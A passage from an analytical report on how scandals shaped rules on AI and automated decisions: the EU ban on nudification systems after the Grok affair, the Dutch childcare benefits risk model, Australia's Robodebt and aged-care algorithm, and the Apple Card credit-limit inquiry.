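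Campaigners disagree about how far the rules should reach. Köver reports that AlgorithmWatch, a German civil-society organisation, warned that making developers liable for every conceivable misuse would stifle open research and leave the market to a few large companies. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models, along with "gateway" sites that send visitors to nudification apps. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that at least two popular nudification sites were already sending photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The sites are clearly responsible for what they offer, but Alibaba's responsibility would depend on how it released the model and how far the sites had changed it.

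### Did Grok cause the ban?

There is much stronger evidence that Grok changed the law than that the fake Biden calls did. The Commission's proposal, published before the scandal, contained no ban, and the earlier outcry in Spain had not produced one. Supporters in the Council spoke of a "Grok amendment", according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The wording also fits Grok, a general system that had poor safeguards. The ban covers such systems, while a rule written only with small nudification apps in mind could have covered only systems made for nudification.

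Some of the resemblance is accidental, however. In November 2025, before the scandal, the Commission had already proposed the part of the regulation that allows it to supervise AI systems built into very large online platforms, a description that closely fits Grok on X. The law passed when it did because of the August deadline. Parliament and the Council also left out the bikini pictures, so they probably did not mean to outlaw everything that had caused outrage on X.

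Without the Grok scandal, the EU might still have banned dedicated nudification apps, since the European Parliament had complained about them and Britain was planning its own ban. But it would probably have done so later, and it might not have included general chatbots. The scandal probably got a ban into a law that was about to pass anyway, and widened what the ban covered.

### Was a new ban necessary?

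EU law already applied to much of the conduct. Under a 2011 directive, member states must punish the production of child sexual abuse material, including realistic artificial images. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives them until June 2027 to make it a crime to create sexual deepfakes and share them with the public, at least where serious harm is likely. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and to reduce those risks.

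Vergnolle argues that the DSA should have prevented the scandal. X had filed three annual risk reports, and none of them mentioned Grok as a possible source of risk. Vergnolle concludes from the legal and technical links between Grok and X that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. One report had also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". On this view, the EU needed to enforce existing law. The Commission's investigation of X had been open for more than ten months when the new ban took effect, and was still undecided.

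According to recital 32 of the new regulation, the "first point of entry" for AI systems built into very large platforms is the same risk assessment that the platforms already carry out under the DSA. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can still investigate and act under the AI Act. But if X can leave Grok out of its risk assessment reports, the first check under the new regulation has the same gap as before.

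The best argument for a named ban is that existing rules are weaker for companies much smaller than X. Shultz and colleagues point out that the DSA's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most sexual deepfakes are on small sites, often outside the EU. The existing rules also apply only after the harm is done, and rely on victims to find and report the images. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites and found 50 of the 720 MEPs depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. That total includes old search results and pages that merely used a politician's name. Manipulated images of eight MEPs, all women, were still online.

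Both arguments can be right, because they concern different companies. The DSA gave the Commission a way to act against X, although it won't be clear whether that was enough until the investigation ends. The DSA offered much less against an obscure website with a few employees. If both arguments are right, Grok prompted the ban but was one of the cases where it was least needed.

Another advantage of a named ban is that companies know what is prohibited. The owner of a site that advertises its ability to undress people has less room to dispute a breach than a platform, which can argue for years about whether it assessed a "systemic risk" properly. For general image models, though, much of the same uncertainty remains, because providers and regulators still have to decide which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate". The Commission published draft guidelines only on the day the ban took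 effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

### What the same law postponed

The regulation that banned nudification systems also postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions on welfare benefits, credit scoring and much of policing, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as lifts, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to comply until its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

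The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the bodies to enforce the rules. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish MEP who steered the bill together with McNamara, called it "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". News coverage often put the ban first, as in MLex's *EU lawmakers approve nudifier app ban in AI omnibus package* (2026).

The Commission had proposed the postponement before the scandal, so Grok did not cause it. The ban may have made the package easier to support for MEPs who disliked the delay, but they voted on everything at once, so the result doesn't show whether it did. People wrongly accused of benefit fraud by a computer program will wait longer for the Act's protection, and the delay attracted far less attention than the ban.

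### The first days of enforcement

On 2 December the Commission formally asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, including the Apple and Google app stores and Google's search engine. It took this first step under the DSA, which is older than the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Fines under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

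Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most appeared to rely on checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent. In a test with a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist, none of the ten rejected the image for its content, and eight began undressing it without payment. Six produced a nude picture for free. The Austrian Greens, who publicised the same research, put that number at five (Grüne, 2026).

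The test was a sensible way to avoid harming anyone, but it cannot prove that a site broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people. A site could claim that it would have rejected a picture of a real person. Mantzarlis therefore suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process photographs or set up a legal way to test them with pictures donated by volunteers.

Regulators could also pressure the companies that keep the sites running. According to the Greens, all ten sites used the internet company Cloudflare, eight let visitors log in with a Google account, and at least five took payment through services such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. The ban does not apply to these companies directly because they do not provide the AI system. Green MEPs Lena Schilling and Kim van Sparrentak want the EU to hold them responsible anyway.

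National authorities are responsible for most of the enforcement, but some countries have none in place. Bos (2026) reported in *Uitkleedapps verboden in de EU, maar handhaving hapert* on 4 December that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not named theirs, sixteen months after the deadline of 2 August 2025. The Netherlands had chosen its data protection authority, but its parliament had not passed the necessary law. Germany was further ahead and had given the job to its Federal Network Agency, with more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act.

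In November, 81 MEPs asked the Commission to enforce the ban from the first day instead of waiting for complaints, according to Grüne (2026). The EU had postponed the high-risk duties partly because national authorities were not ready. It set the ban to apply a year before those duties, although much of the ban's enforcement depends on the same authorities.

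## Which features of a failure enter the rule: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Robodebt

The harm from nudification is visible in the picture, so legislators could define the EU ban largely by what a system produces. A welfare scandal is harder to turn into a category because several things usually go wrong together. A program flags people, officials treat them as cheats, the law imposes a ruinous penalty, and many of those affected are poor or foreign. Legislators who want to prevent a repeat have to decide which of these features will define the category, and a category based on one scandal may not cover the next.

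In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. In Australia, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the federal government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Only the Dutch authority used machine learning, though both cases often appear in lists of AI disasters.

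### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, and up to 96% for those on low incomes. The tax authority runs the scheme. In 2013 it began to check applications and renewals with a program called the risk classification model, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes in detail. Developers built the model by comparing past applications that the authority had classed as correct with those it had classed as incorrect. Each new application received a risk score, which was the sum of its points on several dozen risk factors, some weighted more heavily than others. The model was also partly self-learning, meaning it could adjust itself from experience without a programmer.

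The authority automatically approved applications with low scores. Those with the highest scores went to an official, who could label the applicant a fraudster but had no information about why the score was high.

One of the risk factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people who were not Dutch scored higher. The Dutch government told Amnesty International that using citizenship this way did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected the argument, which seems wrong because citizenship affected a parent's score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, whose July 2020 investigation is Amnesty's main source on the model, found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

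### Harsh rules and human decisions

A high score led to an investigation and an immediate stop to payments. Much of the damage came from the rules that officials then applied. The authority could reclaim everything it had paid if a signature was missing or if the parent had not paid her full share of the cost. Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000 and the state paid 96%, leaving the parent to pay €400. If she paid only €300, the authority could demand the whole €9,600 back. The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

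The poorest families often faced the largest repayment demands because they had received the most in benefits. If a parent already labelled a fraudster had to repay more than €3,000, the authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let her pay in instalments. A clerk could have applied this rule by hand from a list of debts. According to Amnesty International, the authority used the threshold only to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

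Officials also singled out foreigners without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The authority had to show that its new methods recovered enough money to pay for themselves, which gave it a reason to recover as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were true.

In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. Amnesty calls the model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal.

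### Conflicting accounts of the scandal

The computer plays a much larger part in other accounts. *Error 404* (Hadwick, 2023) says the model could stop parents' benefits and demand all the money back "without any human input". Amnesty's version, in which an official reviewed the high-scoring cases, follows the Data Protection Authority's investigation and is probably more reliable. The two accounts overlap because payments stopped as soon as the model selected someone, before any official had found a fault.

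Hadwick also reports that inquiries by the responsible minister found the model's predictions wrong in 94% of cases. This number is difficult to interpret because the model estimated whether an application was inaccurate, while officials decided whether the applicant was a fraudster. If the model flagged a form that a parent had forgotten to sign, its prediction was correct even if an official then wrongly called her a fraudster. Even a model that found every faulty form would have led to unjust demands under the all-or-nothing rule.

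Hadwick puts the number of victims at 40,000. Amnesty International says that the exact number is unknown, but that 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward by June 2021, of whom 19,000 had received compensation. The 42,000 includes people who were not confirmed as victims and leaves out victims who did not come forward. None of these figures separates families the model selected from those officials found in other ways, so they cannot show how much of the scandal was due to AI.

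### What reached the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, three months after the Dutch cabinet resigned, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The final text covers only some features of the scandal.

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The Dutch model would very probably fall under this entry. The fact that an official reviewed each case would not have exempted the model. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a human decision, but never those that profile people, as this one did.

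That a tax authority ran the system matters less than critics feared. Annex III has a separate entry for law enforcement, and recital 59 excludes from it systems intended for "administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities". Hadwick attacked an earlier version of this recital as "completely at odds" with the lessons of the childcare affair. He argues that a tax crime usually differs from an administrative offence only in the taxpayer's intent, which these models do not detect. They look for gaps between people's declared and probable income, so an authority uses the same model for both kinds of case. Any harm from the model has already happened by the time anyone knows whether an offence was criminal.

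The final recital has the same weakness, but it would not have exempted the childcare model, because it affects only the entry on law enforcement, and a tax authority that uses AI to reclaim benefits still comes under the entry on benefits. Hadwick's objection is much stronger for taxes. If the same authority used similar risk factors to choose which self-employed cleaners to audit, and intended the model only for administrative proceedings, neither entry would apply and the system would probably not be high-risk. The agency and the method are the same, and a wrong accusation could be just as expensive, but the duties depend on whether the money is a benefit or a tax.

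Amnesty International found that the tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before it used the model. Article 27 of the Act now requires public bodies, and some private ones, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do to them, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the national regulator of the results.

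An honest assessment of the Dutch model would have had to mention residents without Dutch citizenship. But the body that wants to use the system writes the assessment itself, and Article 27 does not require anyone to approve its plans. Amnesty had asked for a binding assessment that also covered the design and development of a system. The EU postponed Article 27, among other duties, to December 2027.

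Amnesty's more radical demands did not get into the Act. It wanted to ban the scoring of people as potential fraudsters by nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them, and to ban self-learning algorithms in public decisions with legal effects or a major impact on people. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data, but does not forbid a nationality variable as such. It also does not address the rule that turned a €100 shortfall into a €9,600 debt. That was a matter for Dutch benefits law, to which the Dutch parliament added a hardship clause in 2020.

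### SyRI and the order of events

It is doubtful that the childcare scandal put benefits on the EU's list, given the dates and an earlier Dutch case that people often confuse with the scandal.

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a separate program that let Dutch public bodies combine their records, such as those on tax, benefits and housing, to find people who might be committing fraud. They used it only in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil-rights groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had kept the risk model secret, so nobody outside could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The state said that SyRI did not use self-learning methods, which the court could not verify. The court did not need to decide whether SyRI was AI, because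 it objected to intrusion without adequate safeguards.

On 19 February, two weeks after the judgment, the Commission published a white paper on AI that set out its early ideas for the law. A footnote named social security among the parts of the public sector that might count as high-risk. The white paper came before the Data Protection Authority's report, the parliamentary report and the cabinet's resignation. The judgment was probably too recent to have prompted the footnote, although the lawsuit had been running since 2018. The United Nations' expert on extreme poverty had warned about automated welfare systems in October 2019, in a report that Amnesty International cites.

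Public benefits would therefore probably have been on the list without either Dutch case. The best evidence against this is that the Commission's draft of April 2021 used the word "reclaim", which describes exactly what the tax authority had done to parents. But any agency that looks for benefit fraud tries to get money back, so the word is not specific to the scandal.

The scandal is more likely to have influenced Article 27. The Commission's draft did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment. Amnesty demanded one in October 2021, citing the childcare affair as evidence, and the European Parliament added one to its version of the law in June 2023. But other groups were asking for the same thing, and EU data protection law already required a similar assessment when an organisation planned to process personal data in risky ways. The scandal gave supporters a strong example of what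 could happen without an assessment, but it probably did not give them the idea.

### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt began in 2015. Australian welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, while the tax office's records showed what employers had paid that person over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt compared the two by spreading the recorded earnings evenly over the fortnights.

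A simplified example shows what went wrong. Suppose the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight before they lose 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. A woman is out of work for half the year, or 13 fortnights, and correctly receives the full benefit, A$7,150 in all. She then finds a job at A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns A$26,000 in the other half of the year. She owes nothing, because she claimed only while she was out of work.

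Robodebt would divide the A$26,000 by 26 and count her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. On that income her benefit would have been A$550 minus half of A$900, or A$100. The program would calculate that the government had overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and she owed A$5,850.

Averaging is accurate for people whose income never changes, but many people claim benefits because their income has changed. The method was therefore least reliable for the people it was mostly used on. Staff had long used averages too, but they usually checked with employers before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove the program wrong themselves, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

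Robodebt predicted nothing and learned nothing from data, although Hadwick cites it as a scandal caused by a predictive model. Its central step was simple division, which a computer carried out on an enormous scale with little supervision. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) to the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, gives figures that add up to about 1.15 million reviews, though not every review produced a debt. More than 900,000 of them came after the start of 2017, when, in the commission's view, the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent". The scheme did not end until mid-2020, after proceedings in the Federal Court had established that it was unlawful.

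### A promise to consider a law

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and made 56 recommendations, two of which concerned automation in general. In Recommendation 17.1, it said the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It added that where an agency automated decisions, people should have a clear way to seek review, the agency's website should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the "business rules and algorithms". In Recommendation 17.2, it said the government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness.

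Neither recommendation is limited to AI. The commission had just investigated a disaster caused by simple arithmetic, and it defined the problem by what the computer did for the agency. This may be the clearest example in either country of a failure shaping what a proposed rule would cover.

In November 2023 the government accepted both recommendations, which committed it only to considering a law. The same Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet response also said the government had committed to developing a "comprehensive and consistent legal framework". The government held a public consultation in late 2024. More than three years after the Royal Commission reported, Australia still has no general law on automated decisions by government.

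Australia does have one narrower rule, in a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act. From 10 December 2026, businesses and agencies must disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in a computer program that makes, or contributes substantially to, decisions with a significant effect on people. The rule covers any computer program, so it would have applied to Robodebt, but disclosure in a privacy policy would have done little to help someone with a false debt. The amendment left out a right to ask how such decisions are made, which the government had also agreed to introduce.

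Agencies have been slow to disclose their use of automation voluntarily. In January 2026 the Australian information commissioner's office published a study of the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automate decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and none of the 23 had published a policy on the subject.

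In July 2026 the Australian government again announced a framework. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) reported it as one of several AI safety priorities. The attorney-general is to develop rules for automated decisions in federal agencies, with the stated aim of "fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making". Listing the framework as an AI priority creates a risk that its drafters will borrow a definition from AI law, which would leave out Robodebt, the scheme that prompted the recommendation for a framework.

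Without waiting for the government, independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill on 7 September to set one standard for all federal agencies. By her account in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to be open about where they automate decisions, let people oversee and override high-risk ones, and offer a quick review. OPAX's record of the bill's progress, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists no vote as of 7 September. Such bills rarely pass in Australia without the government's support.

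### The aged-care algorithm

A new case did the most to revive the issue in 2026. In November 2025 the Australian government made the Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory for deciding how much support older people receive. A trained assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers, and an algorithm determines the level of funding. A separate algorithm sets the priority of people who need help at home. *Aged care single assessment system*, by the national auditor (ANAO), describes the tool as using "a rules-based algorithm", so it appears to follow instructions that people wrote, as Robodebt did.

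Assessors could not change the result, even if they thought it was plainly wrong. iTnews reported that many people whose health had declined asked for a new assessment and received a lower level of support. By mid-2026 the health department had received 834 requests for an internal review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in April. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the inquiry and called for human oversight and accessible review. Senators from several parties then passed a bill to let assessors overrule the tool, but it had not passed the lower house when iTnews reported on it in July. By September the government had offered a narrower remedy. Kate Chaney MP complained that it applied only to "clearly incorrect" results, and only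 in aged care.

The Ombudsman's report appeared on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), it found that the health department had run the system unreasonably and had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt commission. The content of these matches the commission's recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. The department did not publish information about the funding algorithm until 6 October, and the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether it was enough for outside experts to reproduce the results.

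The investigation did not test how often the tool gives a wrong answer, so it does not prove that this is a second Robodebt. The department also has an argument for uniform scoring, since money for aged care is limited and a standard method should treat people in similar conditions alike. If assessors could change results freely, a person's support might depend on which assessor they got. But this is a better argument for requiring assessors to explain their changes, and for auditing those changes, than for forbidding them.

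The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials replace a decision that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation. It plans to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and the results of an independent review of the algorithms are due in the first half of that year. In late November a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the tool (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*).

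### More automation in the meantime

While the general framework was still pending, Parliament widened the use of automation in another programme, the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled people. A bill to reform it passed on 19 August 2026 and became law the next day, according to the scheme's website (NDIS, 2026). iTnews had reported in July that the bill would allow computer systems to make "evaluative determinations", which include decisions that call for discretion or judgement.

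Ed Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, warned that the bill would let the minister automate decisions that normally rely on human judgement, and would make them harder to review. Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, makes the stronger claim that the law removes the right of appeal. Either way, the change extends automation to decisions that involve discretion. Bad uses of discretion are harder to prove than Robodebt's calculation error, which a payslip could expose.

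Automated penalties for jobseekers have also returned. In *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, Brookes (2026) reported in October that some of the most severe penalties would resume the following week. The government had begun to suspend them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden computer system and failures to apply social security policy properly. The employment department said it was making the necessary technical changes and improving its training. Welfare advocates replied that it had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

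### AI or automated decisions?

The EU AI Act would not have applied to Robodebt. Its list of high-risk uses includes reclaiming benefits, but the list covers only AI systems. The Act defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output, and recital 12 of the original Act excludes systems that only carry out "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Commission's 2021 draft was broader. Its list of AI techniques included expert systems and "statistical approaches", and a lawyer could at least have argued that income averaging was one of these. Legislators later narrowed the definition to exclude ordinary software, although Robodebt had shown several years earlier that such software could cause harm.

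Defining a system by its function avoids this problem, but the wording matters a great deal. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. That would cover many Robodebt notices, but probably not the Dutch fraud labels, because an official applied them. To cover both scandals, a rule has to include partly automated decisions.

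| What the agency did | Is it AI under the EU Act? | Is it a solely automated decision? | Is it at least partly automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch model scored applications for risk | Yes | Not the fraud label, perhaps the stop to payments | Yes |
| Dutch officials investigated every Ghanaian applicant | No | No | Hardly, since officials chose whom to search for |
| Robodebt averaged annual income | No | Yes, where no official checked the result | Yes |
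| Australian tool sets aged-care funding | Probably not | Arguably, since assessors cannot change the result | Yes |

Even the broadest of these definitions barely covers the Ghanaian case, in which people made the discriminatory choice and used a computer to look up names. Anti-discrimination law is a better remedy for that choice than any rule about machines.

The usual objection to a broad definition is that it covers too much. Governments automate millions of trivial decisions, and it would be wasteful to require an impact assessment for a program that renews a fishing licence once the fee arrives. A definition based on technology reduces this burden by exempting simple programs, but a simple program can do as much damage as a complicated one if it decides who gets money to live on. Such a definition also gives agencies a reason to describe their software as something other than AI.

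Canada limits the burden in another way, by tying duties to a system's likely impact. Its 2019 federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers, expressly including rules-based systems. Departments must score each system's impact on a four-level scale. The lowest level carries light duties, and at the two highest a person must make the final decision. The directive would have covered both Robodebt and the Dutch model, even though Canada issued it before the Australian courts had dealt with Robodebt or the Dutch parliament had investigated the benefits scandal. However, it binds only federal departments, and ministers can change it without a vote in Parliament.

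## When the investigation does not confirm the complaint: the Apple Card and credit scoring

In the Netherlands and Australia, official inquiries confirmed most of what the victims had said. In the Apple Card affair of 2019, many people believed that a bank's software discriminated against women, but a regulator with access to the data found no evidence that it did. Several governments were drawing up rules on credit scoring around that time, so the affair helps to show whether a story has to be accurate to change a rule.

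### Two spouses, two credit limits

In August 2019, Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card that people could apply for on an iPhone. Goldman Sachs decided who got a card and how much they could borrow. On 7 November, David Heinemeier Hansson, a Danish software developer with a large online following, began complaining on Twitter that the card was a "sexist program". His limit was 20 times that of his wife, Jamie. Wieczner and Morris (2019) put hers at $57.24. Yet the couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state, where spouses jointly own most of what they earn. Her credit score was also higher than his, according to The Washington Post's *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* (2019). He said customer service staff blamed the algorithm and could not explain the difference.

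Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets, as Engadget's *New York investigates claims of sexism in Apple Card credit limits (updated)* (2019) reported. The story spread much like an availability cascade, helped by a famous brand and two complainants with large audiences. Within days the New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks in the state, announced an inquiry. Goldman Sachs raised both women's limits to match their husbands' and dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months before they could appeal.

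### What the inquiry found

The department looked for both kinds of discrimination that American lending law has recognised. Disparate treatment means deliberately using a characteristic such as sex. Disparate impact means applying a neutral policy that disadvantages one group, either without a good enough business reason or when a less discriminatory policy would work as well.

According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), investigators read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers, made between the card's launch and the first complaints. The department used regression, a statistical method that can compare men and women while holding other recorded characteristics constant, and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics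 had similar results. For everyone who had complained to the department, the bank could also name the factors behind its decision, such as income, debts and missed payments, and none was unlawful.

The department's analysis is much better evidence than the experience of a few couples, and it makes it unlikely that Goldman Sachs used sex as an input or judged women by a different standard. But the report does not give the regression results, the variables, or the average limits for men and women. It also does not explain how the department identified women, which matters because US rules generally forbid card issuers to ask an applicant's sex, so analysts often guess it from first names. New York is not a community-property state, so the Hanssons' applications were presumably not in the data.

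A larger problem is that the comparison takes people's credit characteristics as given, so it cannot show whether women had the same chance as men to build a good record. The department acknowledged that income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination, and that a lawful score can therefore perpetuate it.

The department did criticise how the bank had treated its customers. Goldman Sachs had been under pressure to launch by a particular date and seemed unprepared for applicants who were surprised by its decisions. The department noted that federal law required lenders to explain a refusal but not a low credit limit. Apple's website later listed the kinds of data behind a decision. In June 2020 the companies started a programme that gave some rejected applicants steps to improve their credit. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000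 of them had been accepted for a card.

### How a limit can depend on sex without using it

Lenders assess people individually, but many complainants assumed that spouses who share their finances should get the same terms. The department found that spouses typically had different credit scores. Often only one had signed the mortgage, or one had several cards and the other had just one. A person who only uses a spouse's card as an authorised user may also build a weaker credit record.

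Facts like these can act as a proxy, an input that partly stands in for a characteristic the lender does not use. Suppose 100 married couples each have a mortgage. The husband and wife both signed it in 60 couples, only the husband signed in 30, and only the wife signed in 10. A lender offers a credit limit of $10,000 to anyone who signed a mortgage and $2,000 to anyone who did not.

| | Men | Women | Limit for each person |
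|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the mortgage | 90 | 70 | $10,000 |
| Did not sign | 10 | 30 | $2,000 |
| Average limit | $9,200 | $7,600 | |

The lender never asks applicants their sex, but the average woman's limit is $1,600 lower than the average man's. A regression that holds mortgage status constant would find no difference, because men and women with the same mortgage status get the same limit.

Whether the lender's policy is reasonable depends on how often each group defaults. Suppose that 2% of the signers and 2% of the women who did not sign default, compared with 10% of the men who did not sign. The 40 non-signers then have an average default rate of 4%, twice that of the signers, so the lender has a business reason to treat them as riskier. But the 30 women among them default no more often than the signers, and they get a fifth of the limit because the lender cannot distinguish them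 from the ten riskier men.

Leaving sex out therefore does not prove that a model is fair, and in this example it hides the mistake. The lender may not use sex to correct the mistake, but the rule on disparate impact gives it a reason to look for an input closer to what it wants to know, such as whether someone has been paying the mortgage from a joint account.

A dispute over a proxy ended in July 2025, when the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student-loan company Earnest. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that the company's model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college.

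### Disparities that researchers measured

Better evidence of unequal lending already existed when Hansson complained, though it concerned race and mortgages. Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace had circulated *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* in June 2019. They studied mortgages that lenders sell on to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that take over the risk of default. The companies charge for that risk using a grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the home's value. A difference in interest rates between two borrowers in the same cell of the grid should therefore not reflect their risk of default.

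Within the cells, Black and Latino borrowers paid interest rates 0.079 percentage points higher than others on loans to buy a home and 0.036 points higher on refinancing. The researchers estimated the total cost at $765 million a year. Lenders that relied mainly on algorithms also charged these borrowers more, but the gap was about 40% smaller. In the version published in 2022, the estimate fell to over $450 million a year, and the gap on this type of loan was no smaller at algorithmic lenders than at others.

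Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo raised a serious objection in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021). Borrowers can often get a lower interest rate by paying more upfront. In a sample of government-insured mortgages, Bhutta and Hizmo found similar gaps in interest rates, but differences in upfront payments offset them. They studied a different type of loan, so this does not refute the earlier result. Still, some of the gap Bartlett and colleagues found may come from borrowers' choices or a shortage of cash.

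In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson measured the accuracy of credit scores using records for about 50 million Americans. Scores were between 5% and 10% less accurate at predicting default for low-income and minority borrowers than for others. The main cause was thin files (credit records with little in them) rather than a badly designed model. Lenders who cannot tell which people with thin files will repay tend to treat them all as average, so they turn down many who would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise across groups would cut the gap in mortgage approvals by about half. That estimate comes from an economic model of the market, so it is less certain than the measured difference in accuracy.

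Neither study caused a scandal like the one over the Apple Card. On a $200,000 mortgage, 0.079 percentage points of interest comes to $158 a year, which no borrower would notice without comparing thousands of other people's loans. An applicant with little credit history who is turned down sees only an ordinary refusal.

The two problems also need different remedies. A regulator can compare thousands of loans, so it can use disparate-impact law against unequal pricing. Thin files need more information, such as records of rent payments, which neither an anti-discrimination rule nor an explanation supplies. Adding data may not help either. After the launch, Goldman Sachs let some applicants with little or no credit history submit their record of Apple purchases, but ended the experiment when the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

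### The right to an explanation

American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it. In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated that this requirement applies even when a lender's algorithm is too complex for the lender to understand. In 2023 it added that lenders cannot tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it is not the real one.

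This guidance applied an old duty to new technology, and the Apple Card case probably had little influence on it. The guidance covered refusals of credit, whereas Jamie Hansson had a card with an unexplained low limit. A rule written in response to her case would have covered credit limits too.

The European rule on automated decisions is also much older than the affair. The EU's 1995 data protection directive, which restricted fully automated decisions about people, already named creditworthiness as an example. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced that rule. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered how it applies to SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that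 producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the bureau could refuse on the grounds that the lender had made the decision, and the lender could not explain how the score was calculated.

In February 2025 the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she had a right to an understandable explanation of how her data had led to the result, and that a formula alone would not be enough. Both cases began when little-known people were refused something, and both proceeded under data protection law without a scandal.

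### Credit in the EU AI Act

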